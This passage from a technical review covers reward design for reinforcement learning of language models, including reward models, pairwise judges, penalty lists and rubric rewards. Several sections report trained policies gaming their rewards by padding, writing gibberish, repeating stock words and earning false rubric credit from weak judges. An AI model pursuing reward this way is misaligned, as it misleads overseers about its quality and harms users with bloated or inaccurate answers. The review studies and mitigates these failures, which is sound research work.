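On the filtered pairs, the best reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, agreed with readers 78 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest judge without special training, agreed 73 percent of the time, and small open-weight judges 56 to 60 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Judges fine-tuned on the same data to answer just A or B also reached 78 percent, but those trained to write out their reasons first reached only 72 percent.

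All those test stories were written by people, but in training a reward model has to score stories written by a machine. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 of the prompts, and showed 46 crowd workers the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. The workers chose the higher-scored story 57 percent of the time and the other story 41 percent. Claude's choices did no better than chance. The 57 percent is not quite comparable with the earlier 78 percent, because upvotes pool the tastes of many readers, and individual readers disagree with one another. However, comparing the best story with the worst is easier than ranking a GRPO group, which contains many stories by one policy on one prompt, most of them closer in quality.

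The researchers also read 50 pairs. The winners often had a twist, a joke or clever wordplay, and the losers were dry or confusing, though seldom ungrammatical. These preferences come from one forum, on a site whose users skew male and educated, according to surveys the paper cites. The shortage of ungrammatical losers may matter more for training, because if the data contain little broken prose, the reward model has few examples from which to learn to mark it down.

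### Scores out of ten, and comparisons in pairs

A judge can be used without collecting votes, most simply by asking it for a score out of ten. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim in *CreativeGame* that GPT-class judges default to 7 whatever they read, and that a rise from 7 to 8 can't be told apart from noise. They give no data for this and were generating computer games rather than prose, so the claim is best read as a practitioner's observation. They did act on it, giving the judge's creativity rating a weight of only 0.15 in their reward.

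If they are right, GRPO makes the problem worse. Suppose a judge gives four stories 7, 7, 7 and 8, and the 8 is higher only by chance. The story that scored 8 gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if a correctness check had found one right answer and three wrong ones.

Comparing two stories directly avoids the need for an absolute score. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a judge at Alibaba in *Writing-Zero*. It reads a prompt and two responses, adds a few principles suited to that prompt to a fixed general set, criticises both responses against them, and then scores each from 0 to 10.

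To train the judge, they first collected sample critiques from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude favoured whichever response came first about 60 percent of the time, so they kept a pair only if its verdict matched the human preference in both orders. Reinforcement learning followed. With $S_c$ the judge's score for the response that people chose and $S_r$ its score for the one they rejected, the judge's accuracy reward was

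$$R=\begin{cases}1, & S_c-S_r\ge 2\\[2pt] \dfrac{S_c-S_r}{2}, & 0<S_c-S_r<2\\[4pt] 0, & S_c=S_r\\[2pt] -1, & S_c<S_r.\end{cases}$$

A correct but hesitant verdict of 7.5 against 7 earns only 0.25, which gives the judge a reason to spread its scores out.

Training still requires a number for each response, and comparing every pair in a group of 16 would take 120 judgements. Jia and colleagues instead pick one response at random as a temporary reference. A response that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and every other response gets −1, with no further normalisation. If story B is the reference, stories A and D get +1 while B and C get −1. If story A is the reference, nothing beats it and all four get −1. The method drops groups this lopsided. The size of a win makes no difference, so A's four-point lead over C counts as much as D's one-point lead over B.

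This judge agreed with human preferences on 57.5 percent of 1,036 pairs of creative writing, while a conventional reward model from the same team agreed on 64.7 percent. The comparison was uneven because the reward model was trained on about 200,000 pairs and the judge on about 10,000, and the team had to stop the judge's training early. The team used each of them to train Qwen3-32B-Base, which had no prior fine-tuning.

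| Training signal | WritingBench | Team's own test | Mean length | Mean length of redundant explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 | not reported | not reported |
| Reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The policy trained on the reward model drifted into largely unreadable gibberish and padded its responses with explanations of how well they met the request. Yet it earned the highest WritingBench score of any model that Jia and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-R1. Liao and colleagues used WritingBench to compare their per-group penalty with linear weighting, so those results deserve less confidence than their results on following instructions.

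Comparison alone may not have prevented the collapse, because the two runs differed in their update rule as well as their scorer. The team's test is also a reward model, though they report that it agrees closely with people. The gap shrank when the team started from a fine-tuned model. People then compared 166 pairs of responses and found the judge-trained policy better in 28, worse in 18 and equal in 120.

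### Asking for "more creative" or "better"

Changing a single word of a judge's prompt can change its result. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as judges at each stage of training. The stages are the base model, supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and direct preference optimisation (learning from ranked pairs). OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning. As a competence check, each judge compared 60 short stories with copies that had their words shuffled. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge picked the real story.

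| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, preference optimisation | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, preference optimisation | 40% | 98% |

The fine-tuned Zephyr judge picked the scrambled words 87 percent of the time. It put 99 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers, so the format was not the problem. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as "unusual", which would favor scrambled words. The other trained judges mostly answered "A" whichever text came first.

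These are small models, and the same Zephyr judge picked the real story 88 percent of the time when asked which text was better. When asked which was more "creative", its choices between real stories also varied with the text, so the failure may appear only on nonsense. That would hardly matter for a benchmark, but it matters for training because a policy can start producing nonsense, as the one at Alibaba did, and this judge would then have rewarded it for continuing.

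Even when asked which response was better, the judges picked a story written for the right prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50 to 70 percent of the time. A policy that wrote much the same story for every prompt would lose little reward under such a judge.

The study was designed to test a different worry, that the training which makes a model's prose predictable also makes the model reward predictable prose when it acts as a judge. It found little sign of this. Under "better", no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point, although with only ten prompts the data can't rule out growth of about five points on the widest pairs. An attempt at a cleaner test failed to isolate predictability, because raising the writer's randomness made its stories less predictable but also made some of them incoherent. The two researchers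 read eight pairs blind and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that gives surprising prose lower scores may therefore be penalizing incoherence.

### A short form and a yes-or-no verdict

The best results for a judge as the sole reward come from a much smaller task. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the New Year or the purchase of a car. Their judge applied written principles and returned 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one. To improve the judge's prompt, they had one model write bad greetings that were hard to spot, and another examine the judge's mistakes and draft advice for it.

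In a test on 2,000 greetings, half of them popular with users, the judge was right 85.5 percent of the time and passed 97.7 percent of the popular ones. Its precision was 78.5 percent, so it also passed about 27 percent of the unpopular ones. The policy could therefore earn reward for many greetings that users would not like.

Human graders nevertheless saw a large improvement. They marked each greeting from 1 to 3 on language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and richness, and passed it if the weighted average reached 2. The pass rate rose from 57.6 percent before training to 95.0 percent after it for common occasions, and from 53.8 to 92.4 percent for less common ones. Supervised fine-tuning followed by training on a reward model gave almost the same result, 94.6 and 91.2 percent. Training on the reward model failed to converge without the fine-tuning, so using the judge at least avoided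 that extra stage. The judge passed 96.6 percent of the final greetings for common occasions, close to the human figure, so the proxy reward still agreed with the graders' opinion.

Several features of the task probably helped. A greeting is short, which leaves little room for padding. The reward cannot exceed 1, and when every greeting in a group passes, the rewards are equal and the group does not change the policy. Fewer groups therefore contribute to training as the pass rate nears 100 percent. The graders also judged one greeting at a time, so a policy that sent everybody slight variations on one excellent greeting would have scored just as well.

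### A story reward pushed for 200 steps

A reward model's score has no ceiling, and the policy can keep raising it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, followed what happens to the writing when it does. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, for 200 steps on the prompts that Fein and colleagues had collected. Each step used 32 prompts with 16 stories for each. In one run, the whole reward was the score from Fein and colleagues' Llama-based reward model. In the other, the reward for a story $y$ at step $t$ was

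$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\sum_{j\in B_t}h_j(x,y),$$

where $B_t$ is the current list of penalties and $h_j$ is 1 if the story shows fault $j$ and 0 otherwise.

The language model GLM 5.2 wrote the list of penalties during training. Every five steps, it received 32 recent stories, two from each of 16 groups, with their reward-model scores and a label on those that the reward model favoured within their group. It was told to look for flaws only in the favoured stories, since the reward model already discourages the rest, and to describe each flaw so that a judge could check for it in a single story. A new penalty needed evidence from at least two groups, and a second pass rejected any that repeated an existing one. At most one penalty was added each time. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checked every story against the whole list. A penalty was removed when none of the sampled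 stories triggered it any more. This process ran in the background and did not delay training.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a deduction of 0.5 cancels the gain from a habit that would let a story win 62 percent of the reward model's comparisons against an otherwise equal one, since $\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.62$. A habit that adds more than 0.5 to the reward still raises the combined score. But the penalties add up, so a story with four faults loses two points, enough to offset an 88 percent chance of winning. Baldo and colleagues subtracted the group's mean reward but did not divide by its standard deviation, so these differences reached the update unchanged.

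The same comparison was run on a second task, in which the policy plays a counsellor and writes the next reply to a patient. The reward model for this task was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. To test whether quality really improved, checkpoints were scored on benchmarks that played no part in the reward. EQ-Bench Creative Writing has a judge mark 96 stories on 22 criteria and converts the result to a scale of 0 to 100. MindEval has a judge rate simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6.

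| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward model's score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

With the reward model alone, the story policy reached 58.9 on EQ-Bench and then fell to 54.8, while its training reward kept rising. With penalties, it peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5. Late in training, the reward model scored the unpenalised stories an average of 1.26 points higher than the penalised ones, which corresponds to winning about 78 percent of comparisons. EQ-Bench ranks the two policies in the opposite order. If the benchmark is a fair proxy for quality, training without penalties produced the kind of reversed ranking that Skalse and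 colleagues define.

The penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it. The story policy lost 1.6 points from its peak with penalties and 4.1 without them. Both counselling policies also ended below their peak scores.

### What the policies learned to write

By the end of the run that used only the reward model, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The reward model was trained on votes comparing answers to the same prompt, so it had little opportunity to learn when a story ignores its prompt. It also scores each story separately, so it cannot detect repetition across stories.

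In counselling without penalties, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. More than 90 percent of the final replies had at least one of the 20 faults found in the penalised run, and the average reply had more than four, compared with fewer than two under penalties. In one conversation, a patient said in three words that irritation had taken over. The unpenalised policy recapped the patient's week, offered a bulleted list of exercises and asked what felt workable, while the penalised policy only asked what that moment had looked like. On MindEval, the largest fall was on the scale for natural, unformulaic communication, from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52.

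The habits spread to text that the reward model never scored. At the end of training, 59 percent of the story policy's reasoning traces named the Reddit forum that the prompts came from, up from 1 percent at the start. The policy writes its reasoning before the story, so reinforcing the story also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

The 15 penalties for stories included ones for excessive length, stakes that grow to a cosmic scale, villains who convert after one short speech, and sentimental epilogues. One of the first, added at step 15, penalized fragments of garbled text in the middle of sentences. As at Alibaba, a reward model trained on human preferences had apparently given high scores to broken prose.

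### Retraining the reward model

Baldo and colleagues tested whether a better reward model would remove the need for a list of penalties in counselling. They used the faults they had found to build new training pairs. Each pair matched a reply that triggered no penalty, and that the old reward model scored in its top quarter, with a reply to the same message that triggered at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set hardly changed, rising from 78.48 to 78.61 percent.

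When a policy was trained on the new reward model alone, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. With penalties switched on, GLM 5.2 found 15 faults, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first set. Some clearly are different, such as one-word sign-offs like "Night.", whereas the old faults mostly made replies longer. But stacked questions, menus of options, long restatements of the patient's words and lectures on clinical rationale appear on both lists. Retraining seems to have created new loopholes without fully closing the old ones.

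Longer conversations did not solve the problem either. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model received the earlier replies as input, so it might have penalized a repeated "Okay". But when the reward model was the only source of reward, the MindEval score still rose and then fell, and many of the same faults returned.

### How far to trust the result

No human readers took part in the comparison. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged EQ-Bench, so the penalised policy may have gained partly by avoiding what GLM 5.2 dislikes. Baldo and colleagues had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same counselling conversations. The penalised policy scored higher with all three judges, by 0.45, 0.46 and 0.64 points, though models can share biases. They did not run this check on the stories. The decline of the policy trained on the reward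 model alone is less open to this doubt, because GLM 5.2 had no part in that reward and because readers can see without a judge that nearly everything in those stories is galactic.

It is also unclear how much updating the list contributes. The study does not compare its changing list with a fixed one written before training, which would take fewer resources and might catch the most common faults. The list also has more overlap than intended. It had separate penalties for excessive length, excessive length with repeated plot, and overextended epilogues, so a story could lose 1.5 points for one rambling ending.

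The method has this delay because GLM 5.2 can only describe habits that have already appeared. In the penalised counselling run, replies opening with "Okay" became more common, just as they did in the other run, until a penalty covered them. A fault keeps earning reward if it appears in only one of the 16 sampled groups or if GLM 5.2 does not recognise it as a fault.

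## Rubrics: many graded criteria added into one score

The penalties that Baldo and colleagues collected for stories worked as a checklist of faults. A *rubric* makes the whole reward a checklist. It lists criteria for a response, a judge grades the response on each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Developers use rubrics mainly when no program can check a response but an expert could list what a good one needs, as with requests for medical advice.

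### Building a rubric reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Few expert-written rubrics exist for such questions, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write the rubrics from reference answers. A rubric has 7.5 criteria on average, and each criterion belongs to a category with a hand-picked weight: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). A pitfall is a likely mistake, and a response earns the weight by avoiding it.

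With $c_j$ equal to 1 if the judge finds that response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

One of the published rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (a dangerous excess of acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose), but the recommended starting dose is about 150 mEq because correcting too fast is risky. The table shows scores for two invented answers. The first gives the right dose and a brief reason. The second includes the calculation and a warning against overcorrection but recommends 390 mEq.

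| Criterion | Weight | Short answer, right dose | Long answer, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | no | yes |
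| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 |

The long answer loses only 0.19 for the wrong dose and gains more than that for arithmetic and background. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this compensation as a weakness of the weighted sum and tests grouping criteria, with credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it.

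An answer with the right dose but no formula would also score 0.81 if it met every other criterion, although a missing formula is a much smaller fault than a wrong dose. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to sums for this reason in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, using a statistical model that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones.

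### One sum or one overall mark

The judge can also combine the criteria itself. In this version, Gunjal and colleagues show it the response and the whole rubric, with the category labels, and ask for one rating from 1 to 10. The judge could then give an otherwise thorough answer a low rating because of a wrong dose, but nobody can see how it weighed the criteria.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each kind of reward, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as the judge. The overall mark did best. It improved results over a 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

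A second experiment, which trained on some HealthBench prompts and tested on others, gives an idea of where the improvement comes from.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Overall mark, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Overall mark, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
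| Overall mark, human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer adds twelve. The weights seem to matter less. In another test, rubrics without category labels scored 38.8 percent and full rubrics scored 37.2, and removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

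Besides producing these gains, rubrics let a developer see which criteria a policy has started to meet and rewrite a bad criterion, whereas a reward model gives a single score with no explanation. Rubrics also help the judge. Gunjal and colleagues paired answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately damaged versions, and judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, with small judges improving the most.

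However, in the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded the policies' responses both during training and on HealthBench. Some of the 31 percent may therefore reflect skill at getting high grades from GPT-4o-mini. This is less of a concern for the GPQA-Diamond gain, because those questions have known answers.

### Vetoes, saturation and criteria against reward hacking

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, assembled more than 10,000 rubrics at Ant Group and Zhejiang University. Their criteria have several levels instead of a yes-or-no verdict. For a plain narrative style, for example, a judge scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5 each. They treat the weighted sum as a baseline and describe four changes to it:

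- A veto cancels all other credit when a response fails a critical criterion, such as one that detects reward hacking.
- Saturation shrinks the extra credit for a criterion beyond a threshold, so the policy gains more by fixing a weak point than by perfecting a strong one.
- Interaction terms make the credit for one criterion depend on another.
- A non-linear function widens the gaps between high-scoring responses, whose rewards might otherwise be too close together to guide training.

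*CARE* (2026) gives a formula for a similar veto. With $V$ the set of criteria written to block reward hacking,

$$R_{\text{veto}}(x,y)=R(x,y)\prod_{j\in V}c_j(x,y),$$

so one failed criterion in $V$ reduces the reward to zero. If the correct dose were in $V$, the long answer in the example would fall from 0.81 to 0, and the short one would keep its 0.49.

In early runs, Huang and colleagues' policies quickly learned to exploit individual criteria. The researchers examined the responses with abnormally high rewards, sorted the tricks into types and wrote a defence rubric against them, which they applied in all later stages of training. They report that this prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made longer training useless. A defence rubric written once covers only the tricks that the early policies found, whereas Baldo and colleagues' list of penalties kept changing.

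They also found that training on strict instructions and creative tasks together often lowered overall performance, so they trained on instructions first and open-ended tasks afterwards. With about 5,000 training examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, although its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 83.6 to 81.7. The gain reflects the whole recipe, so it is unclear how much the vetoes or the saturation contributed. One of the seven benchmarks is WritingBench, on which Jia and colleagues' gibberish-writing policy scored very well.

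### Less weight for rules with scattered ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, calculate weights from the ratings themselves. They chose ten safety rules, such as a rule against stereotyping, and had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate both responses in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. They then measured each rule's entropy,

$$H_k=-\sum_s p_k(s)\log p_k(s),$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the share of responses to which rule $k$ gave the rating $s$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on the two source datasets. *ENCORE* therefore sets

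$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with $\tau=2$ by default. The effect is moderate. Suppose that one rule spreads its ratings evenly over five levels ($H=1.61$, using natural logarithms) and another gives 90 percent of responses the same rating and 2.5 percent each of the other four ($H=0.46$). The second rule gets about 1.8 times the weight of the first.

Li and colleagues also prove that fitting the weights to human preferences would give a maximum-entropy rule almost no weight. But the proof assumes that such a rule does not rate better responses higher, which can be false. A yes-or-no rule that passes every preferred response and fails every rejected one has maximum entropy and perfect accuracy. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy, so the method would give it the largest weight even though its ratings give the policy nothing to learn from.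 The method therefore depends on the observed correlation, which comes from ten rules.

*ENCORE* beat equal weights and several other baselines on the safety tasks of RewardBench. That benchmark tests whether a reward model ranks fixed pairs of responses correctly, so we can't infer from this result how well the weights would work against a policy trained to exploit them.

### A judge that credits unmet criteria

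*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric reward can fail. The judge can credit criteria the response does not meet, or the rubric can leave out something that matters.

To study the judge, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge on each of two sets of questions, medical and science. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses on the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On responses from the model before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent of both.

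Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science, so by the end, most of the policy's apparent learning was false credit. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

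HealthBench scores showed the same pattern as the panel's. Under the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while its training reward kept rising. Under the strong judge, its score reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

The false credits, more than 53,000 in all, fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 percent, the response met only part of a compound requirement. In 35 percent, the judge treated something the response left unstated as stated. In 29 percent, the response was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge makes fewer errors of the same kinds.

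In practice nobody knows a judge's weaknesses beforehand, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge, which makes it possible to identify when a policy begins to exploit one of them.

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. They sampled responses with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrank while the panel's scores were improving, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. Their check of this method also shows how little the training had taught. On medical questions, the original model scored 0.75 with the panel when the rubric was in its prompt, while no version trained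 under the weak judge scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

### A rubric that omits what matters

A perfect judge could still reward a bad response if the rubric is incomplete. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. When the panel applied the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same three models judged without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

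| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weights probably explain this. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2 percent of the total weight, while those that require something to be absent, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose by 14.9 percentage points for the first kind and fell by 2.0 for the second. After weighting, the rise added about 13 points to the reward and the fall subtracted less than 0.2.

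Adding material is an effective way to meet criteria that require something to be present, and answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Completeness rose because the rubric rewarded coverage, and conciseness fell because almost nothing in the rubric penalized length. The drop in factual correctness seems to have a similar cause. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for presence also tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. This fits a policy that makes many more claims at about the same error rate. A criterion requiring that the answer contain no incorrect statements does little to prevent this, because the first error already fails the criterion and further errors don't lower the score.

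Disclaimers show the same pattern. The policy met 60 percent of the criteria that required a disclaimer, up from 26 percent, but its safety rating fell slightly.

This evidence is limited because the analysis is correlational and no people compared the answers. Under the instructions for judging without a rubric, a long answer with several errors should also score lower than a short, accurate one. This favours the original model and may partly explain the size of the preference. Answers almost three times as long and a drop of nearly three points in conciseness are harder to explain away.

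On HealthBench's prompts, the same policy's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24. The paper links the weaker effects to HealthBench's better balance, with 22.5 percent of its weight on absence, but that cannot explain the smaller fall in this rating, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria and the judges did not see them. More importantly, the policy's official HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 while the rating fell. HealthBench is itself a rubric, so the gains that Gunjal and colleagues measured on it could hide a similar decline.

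Critics of rubrics can object that a rubric rewards only what its writers put in it. They can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading or bloated. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) gives an extreme example, using questions that cannot be answered from the available evidence. Under one model-written rubric, a response that falsely claimed a probability of exactly 0.0 percent earned 64 more points than an honest one.

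Defenders of rubrics can answer that a developer can at least find and fix an omission in one. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training. A judge without a rubric can penalise faults that nobody anticipated, but the counselling and story policies in the previous section developed many faults that a learned score missed. Mahmoud and colleagues' result is a good reason to keep some evaluation outside the rubric, since the rubric score alone would have shown only improvement.

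### Hiding criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. At each training step, their method removes a random fraction $f$ of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced list, so GRPO can still compare them. Evaluation uses the full rubric. The idea comes from neural-network dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them.

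They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested them every 20 steps on benchmarks whose criteria were not used in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the same test answers. With the full rubric, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 percent. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest model.

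| Criteria removed at each step | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline in score after the peak but hardly changes the peak itself, so a developer who could stop training there would gain little from it. In science, the policy trained on the full rubric lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600, while the one trained with half the criteria lost 16.4. In medicine, removing 60 percent of the criteria lowered the late score to 27.7, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

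The smaller gains may be noise, because Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. The one setting they repeated was a 4-billion-parameter medical policy trained with half the criteria removed, and its two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 percent late in training. The policy trained on the full rubric scored 23.2, so dropout gained three points in one run and nothing in the other. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger than the difference between those two runs, but they also come from single runs.

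There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that dropout removes an easy shortcut. Let $\delta_k$ be a response's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, and suppose that dropout removes each criterion independently with probability $f$. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response's lead over its group has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

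Removing criteria at random multiplies every average lead by the same constant, so on average a shortcut keeps its whole advantage relative to honest improvement. Only the noise in the lead depends on how many criteria it is spread across. Suppose one response leads by a full point on a single criterion and another leads by a tenth of a point on each of ten. With half the criteria removed, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and about 0.16 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks aimed at one criterion, though they present this as a motivation for the method, not an established mechanism.

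Overlapping criteria weaken even that effect. One medical rubric in the training data has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three concern how rare the injury becomes after about age five, and one of these requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit". If dropout removes each criterion with probability $f$, it removes all $r$ versions of a requirement with probability $f^r$. With three versions and $f=0.5$, it removes all of them on one step in eight, and the policy still earns some reward for the same material on the other seven.

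Yang and colleagues therefore also tested *block dropout*, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group together, so their shared requirement disappears on about half the steps. Block dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point gap comes from the setting with repeated runs, where the paper compares each method's later run (25.9 percent against 23.1). In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2 percent against 25.1. Grouping by wording also misses habits such as padding, which can help a response meet many unrelated criteria. If no criterion penalises a fault, the policy can still commit it freely, whichever criteria dropout removes.

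## Fusion rules: sums, products, minimums, gates and ranks

A rubric reward is a weighted sum of criteria, and developers usually combine other reward channels the same way. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), an overview of GRPO and its variants, cites the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, whose developers added an explicitly weighted length reward to the rewards from verifiers and reward models. Other fusion rules are possible, and each rewards different trade-offs between channels.

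Researchers in pattern recognition compared many of these rules long before language models. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Josef Kittler and colleagues (1998) merged the outputs of several classifiers, programs that estimate the probability that an input belongs to each class. One classifier might identify a person by face and another by voice. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, probability theory favours multiplying the estimates, but adding them worked better in their experiments. They explained that a product magnifies errors in small numbers. If three classifiers should report 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, but the last one reports 0.01, the product falls to a tenth of its correct value, while the average falls only from 0.63 to 0.60.

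This result doesn't carry over directly to rewards. Kittler's classifiers all estimated the same fact, so an unusually low estimate was often a mistake. Several judges scoring the same quality are in a similar position, which is a reason to average their scores. Reward channels, however, measure different things, so a zero for length may be accurate.

### Weighted sums

With $s_k$ the score on channel $k$, a weighted sum is

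$$f=\sum_k w_k s_k.$$

Raising $s_k$ by one unit adds $w_k$ to the weighted sum, however high or low the other scores are. The weights therefore fix how much one score must rise to offset a one-unit drop in another.

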